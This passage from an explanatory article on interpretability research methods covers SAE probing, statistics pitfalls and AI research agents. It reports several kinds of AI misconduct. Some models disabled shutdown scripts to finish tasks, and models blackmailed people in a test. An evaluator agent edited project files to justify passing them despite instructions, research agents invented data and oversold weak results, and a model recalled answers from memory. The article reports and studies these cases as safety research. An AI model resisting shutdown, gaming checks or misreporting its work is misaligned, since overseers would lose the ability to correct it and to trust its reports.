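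They did worse than logistic regression, an ordinary linear probe, when the test data differed in kind from the training data. One feature was labelled "mentions of living rooms", with no indication that it depended on the language. It detected the phrase "living room" in English with an AUC of 0.99. When the researchers translated the text into French, the AUC fell to 0.64, and the feature didn't respond to the French phrase at all.

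The result that looked best for SAEs depended on a weak baseline. Most of the probes used only the last token's activations. When Kantamneni and colleagues instead took each feature's strongest activation anywhere in the text, SAE probes beat the baseline much more often. They then let the baseline use the whole text too, with a probe that learns which tokens to attend to.

| SAE probes use | Baselines use | SAE probes win |
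|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
| Strongest activation at any token | Last token | 19.6% |
| Whichever of the two does better | Last token or all tokens, whichever does better | 8.7% |

*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that the researchers wanted SAEs to win, but promising results for SAEs kept disappearing once they looked hard for a strong baseline.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* also compared eight SAE designs from a period of just over a year. The newer designs gave slightly better probes, but the trend wasn't statistically significant. The researchers' post concludes that reconstruction error may be a poor guide to usefulness. Sharper features might still help on other tasks, and the paper describes probing as only a proxy for an SAE's value.

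### What sparse autoencoders turned out to be good for

SAEs did better when researchers didn't know what they were looking for. In an early version of Smith and colleagues' experiment, one of the SAE features that best separated harmful from harmless requests activated on question marks. Only the harmless dataset contained questions, so a probe could have learned to detect punctuation. The team removed this and other differences in format before comparing methods. Without that clean-up, the linear probe might have learned the same shortcuts, so its excellent score is partly due to the SAE.

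Kantamneni and colleagues found similar problems in public datasets. In one, text by ChatGPT was more likely to end in a full stop and human text in a space. In another, which labels sentences as grammatical or not, one feature often didn't match the labels, and in many of those cases the labels seemed to be wrong. The researchers used three language models to classify 1,000 of the sentences, and the models' combined vote differed from the dataset's label for 25% of them. An earlier check with native speakers had found 13% disagreement, so mistakes by the language models may account for some of the 25%.

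Ordinary probes also exposed both problems. Reading the text that most activated a probe, out of a large collection, raised the same suspicion about full stops. So the SAE may only have saved time, though that can be valuable. On the sentences with apparently wrong labels, the single SAE feature was also more accurate than a probe trained on the faulty labels.

The DeepMind team also describes a discovery by researchers studying why models invent facts, who came across SAE features that seemed to respond to people and things the model knew about. Steering with these features made the model invent answers when it would otherwise have said "I don't know", or the reverse. The team thinks this is good evidence because the search for the features had nothing to do with refusing to answer. Overall, it considers SAEs useful for discovering unexpected things, but thinks a researcher who already knows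 what to look for should build a dataset and train a probe. The team reduced its work on SAEs because the benefits didn't seem to justify the field's investment. It mentions a possible exception, in which SAEs made better classifiers for personal information, though not on English text alone.

### Self-preservation or an unclear instruction?

A simple method can settle a question that seems to require examining the model's internals. Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, found that some models interfere with attempts to shut them down. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025) examines why Gemini 2.5 Pro did this.

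The model had to solve a series of maths problems on a computer. A message warned that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown before the model had finished them all. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script, which was on the same computer, even though the prompt had asked it to allow the shutdown.

One explanation was that Gemini resisted shutdown to protect itself. Another was that it had conflicting instructions, to finish the problems and to accept the shutdown, and sometimes prioritized the first. The team read the model's written reasoning, which pointed to the second explanation. They then added a statement to the prompt that allowing the shutdown came before everything else. If Gemini was protecting itself, it should still have resisted at least some of the time, but it always complied.

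The experiment needed no access to the model's activations, and it tested a prediction that could have failed. But it is stronger evidence against a powerful drive for self-preservation than against a weak one, because a clear instruction might override a weak drive. Some readers also objected that the original request wasn't very ambiguous. A model that resists shutdown to finish its task could be dangerous even if it has no drive for self-preservation, since almost any goal is easier to achieve if nobody switches the model off.

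The explanation may not hold for other models either. In *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, Palisade used increasingly firm prompts, the last of which said that allowing the shutdown took priority over "literally any other instruction". Clearer instructions reduced resistance but didn't end it in OpenAI's reasoning models. Palisade's 2026 paper, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models and found that they differed greatly in how often they resisted. The models were also less likely to obey the instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt, where developers normally put their most important instructions. Ambiguity alone can't easily explain this, because moving an instruction doesn't make it less clear. DeepMind's result therefore explains one model's behaviour in one setting well, but the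 remaining cases need separate explanations.

### Can a good score replace understanding?

A method can score well on any proxy task without advancing the goal the task stands for. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that recognises only explicit admissions, such as a model writing "I should lie now". It could get a perfect score on a test where every lie comes with such an admission, yet miss every lie that doesn't. The team recommends regularly asking how the score could improve without real progress, testing on other data, and replacing the task when it is no longer a good proxy.

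The Sonnet 4.5 example shows how hard this can be. Several steering vectors stopped the model from saying that it was in a test without making it more likely to blackmail anyone. A researcher who measured only what the model said would have rated them as complete successes, although the model may still have recognised the test. The vector that did increase misaligned behaviour may have contained something related to misalignment as well as test awareness, which would also explain the increase. The DeepMind team doesn't think this happened, but lists it as important to check.

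A second objection is that researchers can control a model without understanding it. The Sonnet intervention worked even though the researchers had a very incomplete picture of the model's internals. A method can also explain a mechanism correctly and still do worse than prompting on a practical task. Critics worry that if projects are continued only when they beat simple methods on such tasks, researchers will stop asking whether they have learned anything about the model.

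The team replies that a proxy task can test understanding directly, and the audit is one example. Another is a project on what language models learn from reasoning training. The researchers noticed that the trained model differed most from the original at the start of certain sentences, such as those that begin with "Wait" and go back over earlier steps. They suspected that the original model could already do this but didn't do it at the right times. So they had the original model write the answers and used the trained model only to determine when to go back. This recovered a substantial part of the improvement from training, which would have been surprising if training had mainly taught new skills.

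This is a good reply to the claim that proxy tasks measure only control. But the experiment and the shutdown study both test explanations of behaviour, not circuits. Someone who wants to know which components carry out an algorithm would still need to test a circuit for faithfulness and completeness.

The gap between use and understanding has become more visible with methods such as NLA, which have a language model describe another model's activations in words. NLA's developers warn that nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a given description, and that the describing model may infer things the activation doesn't contain. For example, it could report that the other model was thinking about being tested when it wasn't. Such a description can still be a useful lead, but it needs the same independent checks as any other hypothesis.

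### How long should basic research wait?

The two-week limit is the most disputed part of DeepMind's advice. One critic argued that researchers can almost never say in advance how an important discovery will be useful. Newton and Darwin couldn't have planned the uses of their theories before they had the theories, and a demand for results within ten years might have made them work on something else.

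The team accepts that this may be true, and its members disagree about how much undirected research the field needs. Its claim is about the next researcher choosing a project. It expects curiosity-driven work to attract too many people because many researchers enjoy it most, so it thinks a move towards practical work would be an improvement. It also describes the two weeks as a point to stop and decide. A researcher can still spend years on one hard problem, trying a new approach every two weeks.

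Lindsey's team at Anthropic works differently, and the DeepMind team considers it unusually successful. Lindsey finds practical tasks useful as a final check but not much help before then. In one project he supervised, the researchers started by asking what a chat model's "Assistant" character is. They explored for a month or two without a clear goal before they found a direction that seemed to represent it. They thought of practical tests only after that, such as whether pushing the model along this direction made it harder to manipulate. A strict two-week limit might have ended the project. The DeepMind team thinks the exception is justified because Lindsey's team has good judgement and, unlike most researchers, early access to new models, where there is much to discover.

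In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), Christopher Potts, a linguist and AI researcher at Stanford, argues that AI needs deep theories in the way that epidemiology needs genetics. He acknowledges the lack of results in safety so far. When a version of GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, people noticed the problem from its behaviour and fixed it by changing the model's training and instructions. As far as the public knows, analysis of its internals played no part. If his livelihood depended on assessing a model's risks, Potts would rely on behavioural tests in the near term and invest in interpretability for when those tests begin to fail.

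Potts encourages his colleagues with a list of fields that people once thought useless, including number theory before modern encryption. The list shows that a field can become useful late, but fields that never became useful don't appear on such lists, so it is little evidence of how likely this is.

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, disputes the idea that ambitious research lacks feedback. He agrees that researchers need a way to measure progress, and proposes increasingly strict tests of explanations. One test is to replace a feature's activations with those its written explanation predicts and see whether the model still works. Every method currently scores zero on the strictest tests that he and his colleagues can think of.

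Gao's evidence of progress comes from models that his team trained to have few connections. In these models, the team can explain behaviours about as complex as the choice between "Mary" and "John" with around six neurons and attention channels. Wang and colleagues' circuit for that choice has 26 heads with 64 channels each, or 1,664 channels, and leaves out the neurons. Gao's team also used a stricter ablation, which replaced everything outside the circuit with averages over general text instead of averages over similar sentences. This comparison overstates the progress, because Gao's team built new models that were easier to explain, while Wang and colleagues studied an existing one. Gao acknowledges this but expects that the approach can be extended to existing models.

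He wants such detailed explanations for two reasons. Detailed explanations could distinguish between hypotheses that predict the same behaviour, such as that a model is honest or that it is only pretending to be. They might also show why a safety method works, which would give researchers some warning before it fails on a new kind of model. One reader replied that no person could hold all the detail of a large network in mind, and that self-repair makes even approximate explanations unreliable. The reader also asked how this approach differs from pragmatic research if it aims only to answer particular questions better.

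The DeepMind team doesn't want ambitious research to stop, and Gao wants measurable progress, so they agree on more than their titles suggest. They disagree about what to measure. The team would judge a reverse-engineered circuit by what it helps someone do, while Gao would count a more faithful explanation as progress even if nobody can use it yet. DeepMind's experience with SAEs is a reason to be wary of Gao's approach, since reconstruction improved for a long time without much practical gain. But his tests require more than low reconstruction error, and it would be hard for a wrong explanation to pass them.

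The dispute was still open in 2026. Barez and colleagues treat pragmatic and ambitious interpretability as two of six research orientations, and list how well proxy tasks represent the real goal as an open problem. Others have tried to combine the two. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* argues that each gets something important right and misses something else. The research agenda *Automated interpretability driven model auditing and control* proposes judging explanations by whether experts can use them to find a model's errors and whether software can then fix those errors. A method can't pass this practical test by improving a score without explaining anything, provided that the experts rely on the explanation.

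## What goes wrong between the experiment and the published claim?

Few readers rerun a paper's experiments. They see the results and descriptions that the researchers chose, so even a sound experiment can leave readers believing something false. Nanda estimates that at least half of papers are basically useless because the researchers weren't sceptical enough, though this is his judgement rather than a count. He often dismisses a paper because he can see that its results have a simple, boring explanation that nobody tested. Joshi and colleagues also report a figure of about half, but they measured wording, so their figure doesn't confirm his.

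### Choices made after seeing the results

Researchers can usually measure a result in several reasonable ways. In the invented patching experiment on "Mary" and "John", the same patch gave a recovery of 0.75 by logit difference and about 0.90 by probability. Both calculations are correct, but if the researcher does both and reports only the second, readers won't know that they are seeing the higher of two numbers. The problem grows with every extra layer, prompt set or measure the researcher tries, as with any multiple comparison.

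Researchers may also decide when to stop collecting data based on the results. Suppose an intervention has no effect, and a researcher tests it on up to five equal batches of sentences. After each batch, the researcher calculates a p-value from all the data so far and stops if it is below 0.05. The chance of a false positive is then about 14%, not 5%. Each p-value is correct on its own, so readers can't see the problem if the paper reports only the last one. A researcher makes the same mistake less formally by trying another prompt or steering strength after a disappointing result but writing up a pleasing one immediately.

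In *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers* (2025), Nanda asks researchers to track which results came before they formed their claim and which came after, because explaining a result is much easier than predicting it. He also thinks a p-value threshold of 0.05 is too lenient, and distrusts exploratory results unless the p-value is below 0.001. He cites a study of 103 attempts to replicate psychology findings, in which 74% of findings with p-values of 0.005 or less replicated, compared with 28% of those between 0.005 and 0.05. These rates may not carry over to interpretability, where researchers can often generate thousands more sentences. With that much data, even a negligible effect can have a tiny p-value, so effect size also matters.

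Even a successful prediction can mislead. Nanda worked out the matrix-based algorithm for the permutation networks before his team had its main evidence, and he felt very confident when the evidence matched it. By his own account, later work found that the networks were doing something else that happened to involve the same area of mathematics.

### Undetected errors and unreported failures

A program can run without an error and still compute the wrong thing. For example, when sentences differ in length, software often adds padding to the end of the shorter ones. A script that always patches the last position would patch the padding in those sentences instead of the final "to". The patch would have no effect there, and a researcher might conclude that nothing important happens at "to".

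People tend to search harder for mistakes when they dislike a result. Suppose a project contains ten errors that favour its hypothesis and ten that count against it. If the researchers catch nine of the unfavourable errors but only three of the favourable ones, seven of the eight that remain will favour the hypothesis.

Nanda advises researchers to assume there is a mistake and ask what it could be. He tries to rewrite the code for a key experiment from scratch, or to get the same evidence in a different way. He thinks researchers should ideally verify every experiment they mention in a paper, or at least three quarters of them. Different kinds of evidence help because a single bug is less likely to affect all of them.

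Leaving out failures can mislead readers even if every reported number is right. If 20 teams try a method that doesn't work, and each has a 5% chance of a false positive, there is a 64% chance that at least one team will get a positive result. If only teams with positive results publish, all the published evidence will favour the method. The same can happen within a project that tests steering on 12 behaviours and describes only the three where it worked.

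Nanda says interpretability researchers have reacted only positively when he published negative results. But he is an established researcher, and he acknowledges that conference reviewers often prefer new and exciting findings and that publication matters more for people early in their careers. A negative result needs as much detail as a positive one, because readers have to judge whether the method failed or the researchers made a mistake.

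### The assumptions behind a causal claim

A paper can report every result and still not say what has to be true for its conclusion to follow. In causal research, these conditions are called identification assumptions. For activation patching, Lin and Liu list three:

- The chosen components account for every causal route to the behaviour.
- The patch doesn't activate a route that is normally dormant.
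- The output measure captures the behaviour that the researchers want to explain.

A good score doesn't show that these assumptions hold. For example, a patch can have a large effect through a dormant route, as in Makelov and colleagues' toy network. Lin and Liu audited ten papers on circuits, SAEs, probes and maps between networks and algorithms to find out how often papers present such a score as support for a causal claim without stating the assumptions.

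| Question | Yes | Partly | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the paper have a section on its identification assumptions? | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| Does it include a test that could count against them? | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Does it use a score as causal support without stating them? | 5 | 3 | 2 |

"Partly" in the first row means that a paper discussed some assumptions but had no section for them. Both papers that clearly separated scores from assumptions were about how interpretability methods fail.

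Lin and Liu then extended the audit to 30 papers and again found none with a section on identification assumptions. They counted 19 or 26 papers that used a score in place of the assumptions, depending on how they settled disagreements between the two coders.

The evidence is weaker than these totals suggest. Lin and Liu picked the first ten papers by hand, and one person coded them, so the results can't show how common the problem is. For the 30 papers, the coders saw only abstracts and basic details such as the title and venue. Abstracts don't have sections, so a count of zero was almost guaranteed and is very weak evidence about the full papers. Lin and Liu defend using abstracts as the part readers are most likely to see, but that doesn't justify treating the missing sections as their most robust finding.

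The coders also often disagreed. On how well a paper disclosed its assumptions, they gave the same answer for 57% of papers. Cohen's kappa corrects this figure for the agreement one would expect by chance, which works out here at about 42%:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed} - \text{chance}}{1 - \text{chance}} = \frac{0.57 - 0.42}{1 - 0.42} \approx 0.26$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Lin and Liu argue that the disagreement supports their case, since clearly stated assumptions would be easy to code. But vague coding rules or the difficulty of judging a paper from its abstract could also explain the disagreement.

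Some of the codes for the first ten papers seem harsh. The audit gives Wang and colleagues a "no" for tests that could count against their assumptions, but they did test whether their circuit was complete, which is close to the first assumption in the list above, and reported that it failed the hardest version of the test. Lin and Liu also describe this work as patching 10 heads, although the circuit has 26. Still, none of the ten papers, several of which are very influential, seems to set out its causal assumptions in one place.

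Lin and Liu's proposed rule has five parts:

1. Say in the abstract whether the paper makes a causal claim or only reports an association.
2. If the claim is causal, name the strategy that supports it.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with the reasons and evidence for each.
4. For each core assumption, test it, show how the conclusion would change without it, or say what finding would count against it.
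5. Discuss what remains of the conclusions if important assumptions fail.

To follow the rule, Wang and colleagues would write in their abstract that activation patching supports a causal claim about the Mary and John circuit if the circuit is complete and patching activates no parallel route. Because the circuit isn't fully complete, the fifth part of the rule would also require them to say what the circuit still explains.

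Lin and Liu borrow the rule from econometrics, where papers usually state the assumptions behind a causal claim near the beginning. They accept that the practice hasn't ended disputes in economics and that researchers might fill the new section with standard phrases. They want reviewers to look for assumptions that could really fail. Researchers who see their work as engineering can avoid the rule by not using causal language. Nobody has tested whether the rule would make papers more accurate, but it would at least help critics find the weak point.

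### What happened when an AI system reran 30 projects

Listing assumptions doesn't help if the code doesn't do what the paper says. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) introduces MechEvalAgent, an AI evaluator that checks whether the two match. It reads a project's report and code, runs the code, and has a fresh copy of the model repeat the experiments without seeing the report. It also tests whether the findings hold on new inputs or models.

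The test covered 30 projects. In ten, AI agents tried to replicate known results, such as the Mary and John circuit. In another ten, agents explored open questions, such as how a model represents sarcasm. The last ten were published projects by human researchers. Over 90% of the projects had at least one reproducibility failure, and 80% had at least one coherence failure, meaning that the plan, code, results and conclusions didn't fit together or lacked support.

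These percentages sound alarming partly because projects could fail so easily. A project failed a checklist item if any of three evaluation runs marked it as failed, and one failed item was enough to count against the project. Ten reproducibility items apply to every project. Suppose each run had a 5% chance of wrongly failing a perfect project on each item. If the errors were independent across items but the three runs always agreed, the project would have a 40% chance of at least one failure. If the errors were also independent across runs, the chance would be 79%.

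Some items also have little to do with whether a result is true. One penalises repeated code. The coherence figure largely reflects a lack of error bars and significance tests. All 20 agent projects and four of the ten human ones lacked them, and these 24 of 30 projects (80%) include every project with a coherence failure. Leaving out error bars is a fault in a report, but the conclusion may still be correct.

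The individual cases are more informative because they differ so much in what they mean for the conclusion.

| Problem | What it means for the conclusion |
|---|---|
| An agent's code failed because two arrays had different shapes, and the agent fixed it in the next step | Nothing |
| An agent copied the same block of code for each new input | Nothing |
| An agent calculated a correlation on only the first 20 examples without saying so | The correlation rose from 0.66 to 0.72 on the full dataset, so the finding held, but the report misdescribed its evidence |
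| A human project lacked the code for its probes and its tests against attacks | Other researchers can't check those results |
| Ablating an agent's circuit had only 0.73 times the effect of ablating random components | The evidence contradicts the claim that the circuit is important |
| An agent's Mary and John circuit kept −4.2% of the model's performance, but the report said the evidence "strongly supports" the hypothesis | The evidence contradicts the conclusion |

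The human judge missed the correlation problem, and someone who read only the report probably would have too. Versions of the evaluator that couldn't run code agreed with the human judges only about 45% of the time, compared with over 80% for the full system. The talk *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability* describes another problem, where agents claim to have done ablation studies that don't match their code.

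MechEvalAgent found 67 of the 87 problems that the human judges identified, and reported 51 that they had missed. The judges were three of the paper's authors, and each project was assessed by only one of them. They also rated the quality of MechEvalAgent's reports at more than 4.7 out of 5 on average, and independent judges might have given lower scores. Some of the 51 extra problems may be trivial, since the judges often disagreed with MechEvalAgent about repeated code.

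The judges and MechEvalAgent each caught mistakes that the other missed. One judge criticised an agent for switching to a larger model without a reason, but the code showed that it switched only when the first model failed to load. In another project, a judge noticed, but MechEvalAgent did not, that a neuron's reported score came from a single translation task, although the report implied that it was an average over all the tasks.

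The evaluator also had some of the faults it was meant to find. In early runs, it sometimes edited a project's files to justify a pass, even though it had been told not to. Bai and colleagues then restricted its access to the files. They also noticed that it tended to avoid giving negative feedback and used unclear wording in the checklist as a reason to pass a project.

### AI agents as interpretability researchers

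Interpretability suits AI agents in some ways. *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability* calls it a "dream problem" for them, because most experiments need only a model and a computer, and interventions can test many of the claims. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes agents that propose competing explanations of a feature and test them on specially written prompts.

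Agents can also repeat human mistakes much faster. Goodfire, an interpretability company that uses agents every day, reports in *You and Your Research Agent* that they tend to be too optimistic. Some invented data when a bug stopped them from getting real results. Others presented weak results as meaningful, or emphasised the one input in a hundred that worked. They also mistook bugs for breakthroughs, such as when they accepted 100% accuracy without suspicion. An agent developing software can run tests to see whether it has finished, but an experiment has no such test, so the agent has to judge when to accept a negative result. Goodfire uses a second agent to criticise the first one's work and expects many of these habits to fade as models improve.

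One way to evaluate an interpretability agent is to give it a circuit that people have already explained and see whether it reaches the same explanation. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) tried this with six published analyses in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*. They told an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 model, which components were in each circuit, and it had to work out what each one did by looking at attention patterns, patching activations and designing new prompts. GPT-5 then compared the agent's descriptions with the published ones.

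The agent did fairly well, but no better than the same model given a fixed set of results and asked to explain them in one attempt. Haklay and colleagues point out that this comparison doesn't account for how each system reached its answer. The agent tested its ideas on new sentences, for instance by changing "gave a drink to" to "talked to", while the simpler system couldn't test anything.

A more serious problem was that Claude could give one of the answers from memory. When Haklay and colleagues asked about the Mary and John circuit without providing any experimental results, Claude listed specific heads and their roles. GPT-5, the judge, also showed signs of having memorised the circuit. This would have been hard to spot from the agent's work, which never mentioned recognising the task, mostly avoided the published terms and still contained mistakes. For another circuit, Claude guessed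 an algorithm similar to the published one without doing any experiments. Goodfire's agent rediscovered a feature in a genomics model that a preprint had already described, so it may also have relied on memory if the preprint was in its training data.

To find out how much the agent relied on memory, Haklay and colleagues mixed its experimental results with randomly shuffled ones. With a share $\alpha$ of shuffled data, the agent saw

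$$(1-\alpha) \times \text{real result} + \alpha \times \text{shuffled result}$$

The model's accuracy on the Mary and John circuit fell substantially only when the noise level $\alpha$ was above 0.7, so it did use the experiments. The small effect of weaker noise could mean that the model relied on memory, or that the results were still readable. If a head gives 80% of its attention to "Mary", the noisy result still gives "Mary" at least 32% when $\alpha$ is 0.6. Newer models may be better at experiments, but they have also had more chances to memorise the literature.

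The published answers weren't always reliable either. Earlier researchers had called one head in Pythia-160M a "previous-token" head, but the agent couldn't find this pattern consistently. Haklay and colleagues checked 150 passages of general text and found that the head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases. The label may still be right for the sentences in the original study, but an agent shouldn't get a lower score for doubting it.

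Haklay and colleagues therefore propose a test that needs no published answer. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's output. This gives a distance between any two heads, which they use to score an agent's groups of similar heads. For a head whose average distance is $a$ to the rest of its group and $b$ to the nearest other group, the score is

$$\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

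With $a = 0.20$ and $b = 0.25$, the score is 0.20. For the Mary and John circuit in GPT-2 small, random groups averaged −0.28, the agent's groups 0.03 and the published groups 0.21.

This test does not use memorised answers as its standard, but it scores only how an agent groups the heads. An agent could group them correctly, describe every one wrongly and get the same score as one that described them correctly. Haklay and colleagues present the test as a proof of concept.

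### Rewriting an overclaim

The last step is to word the claim to match the evidence. Nanda distinguishes claims that something happened at least once from claims that it generally or always happens. For example, the backup heads that Wang and colleagues found prove that self-repair exists, but one circuit can't show that it is common. Researchers can also limit a claim to particular conditions or hedge it with words such as "suggestive evidence".

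Suppose the abstract of an invented paper says:

> We have discovered the mechanism that language models use to work out who receives an object.

The researchers had ablated one attention head in GPT-2 small, and the model's preference for the right name became weaker. They had studied one model, so "language models" is too broad. "The mechanism" is too strong for an ablation of a single head, which doesn't reveal the steps of an algorithm. The model also only had to prefer one name to another, which it might do without representing who receives anything. Finally, the abstract leaves out a second experiment in which the effect was much smaller. A better version would be:

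> In GPT-2 small, ablating one attention head weakens the model's preference for the right ...
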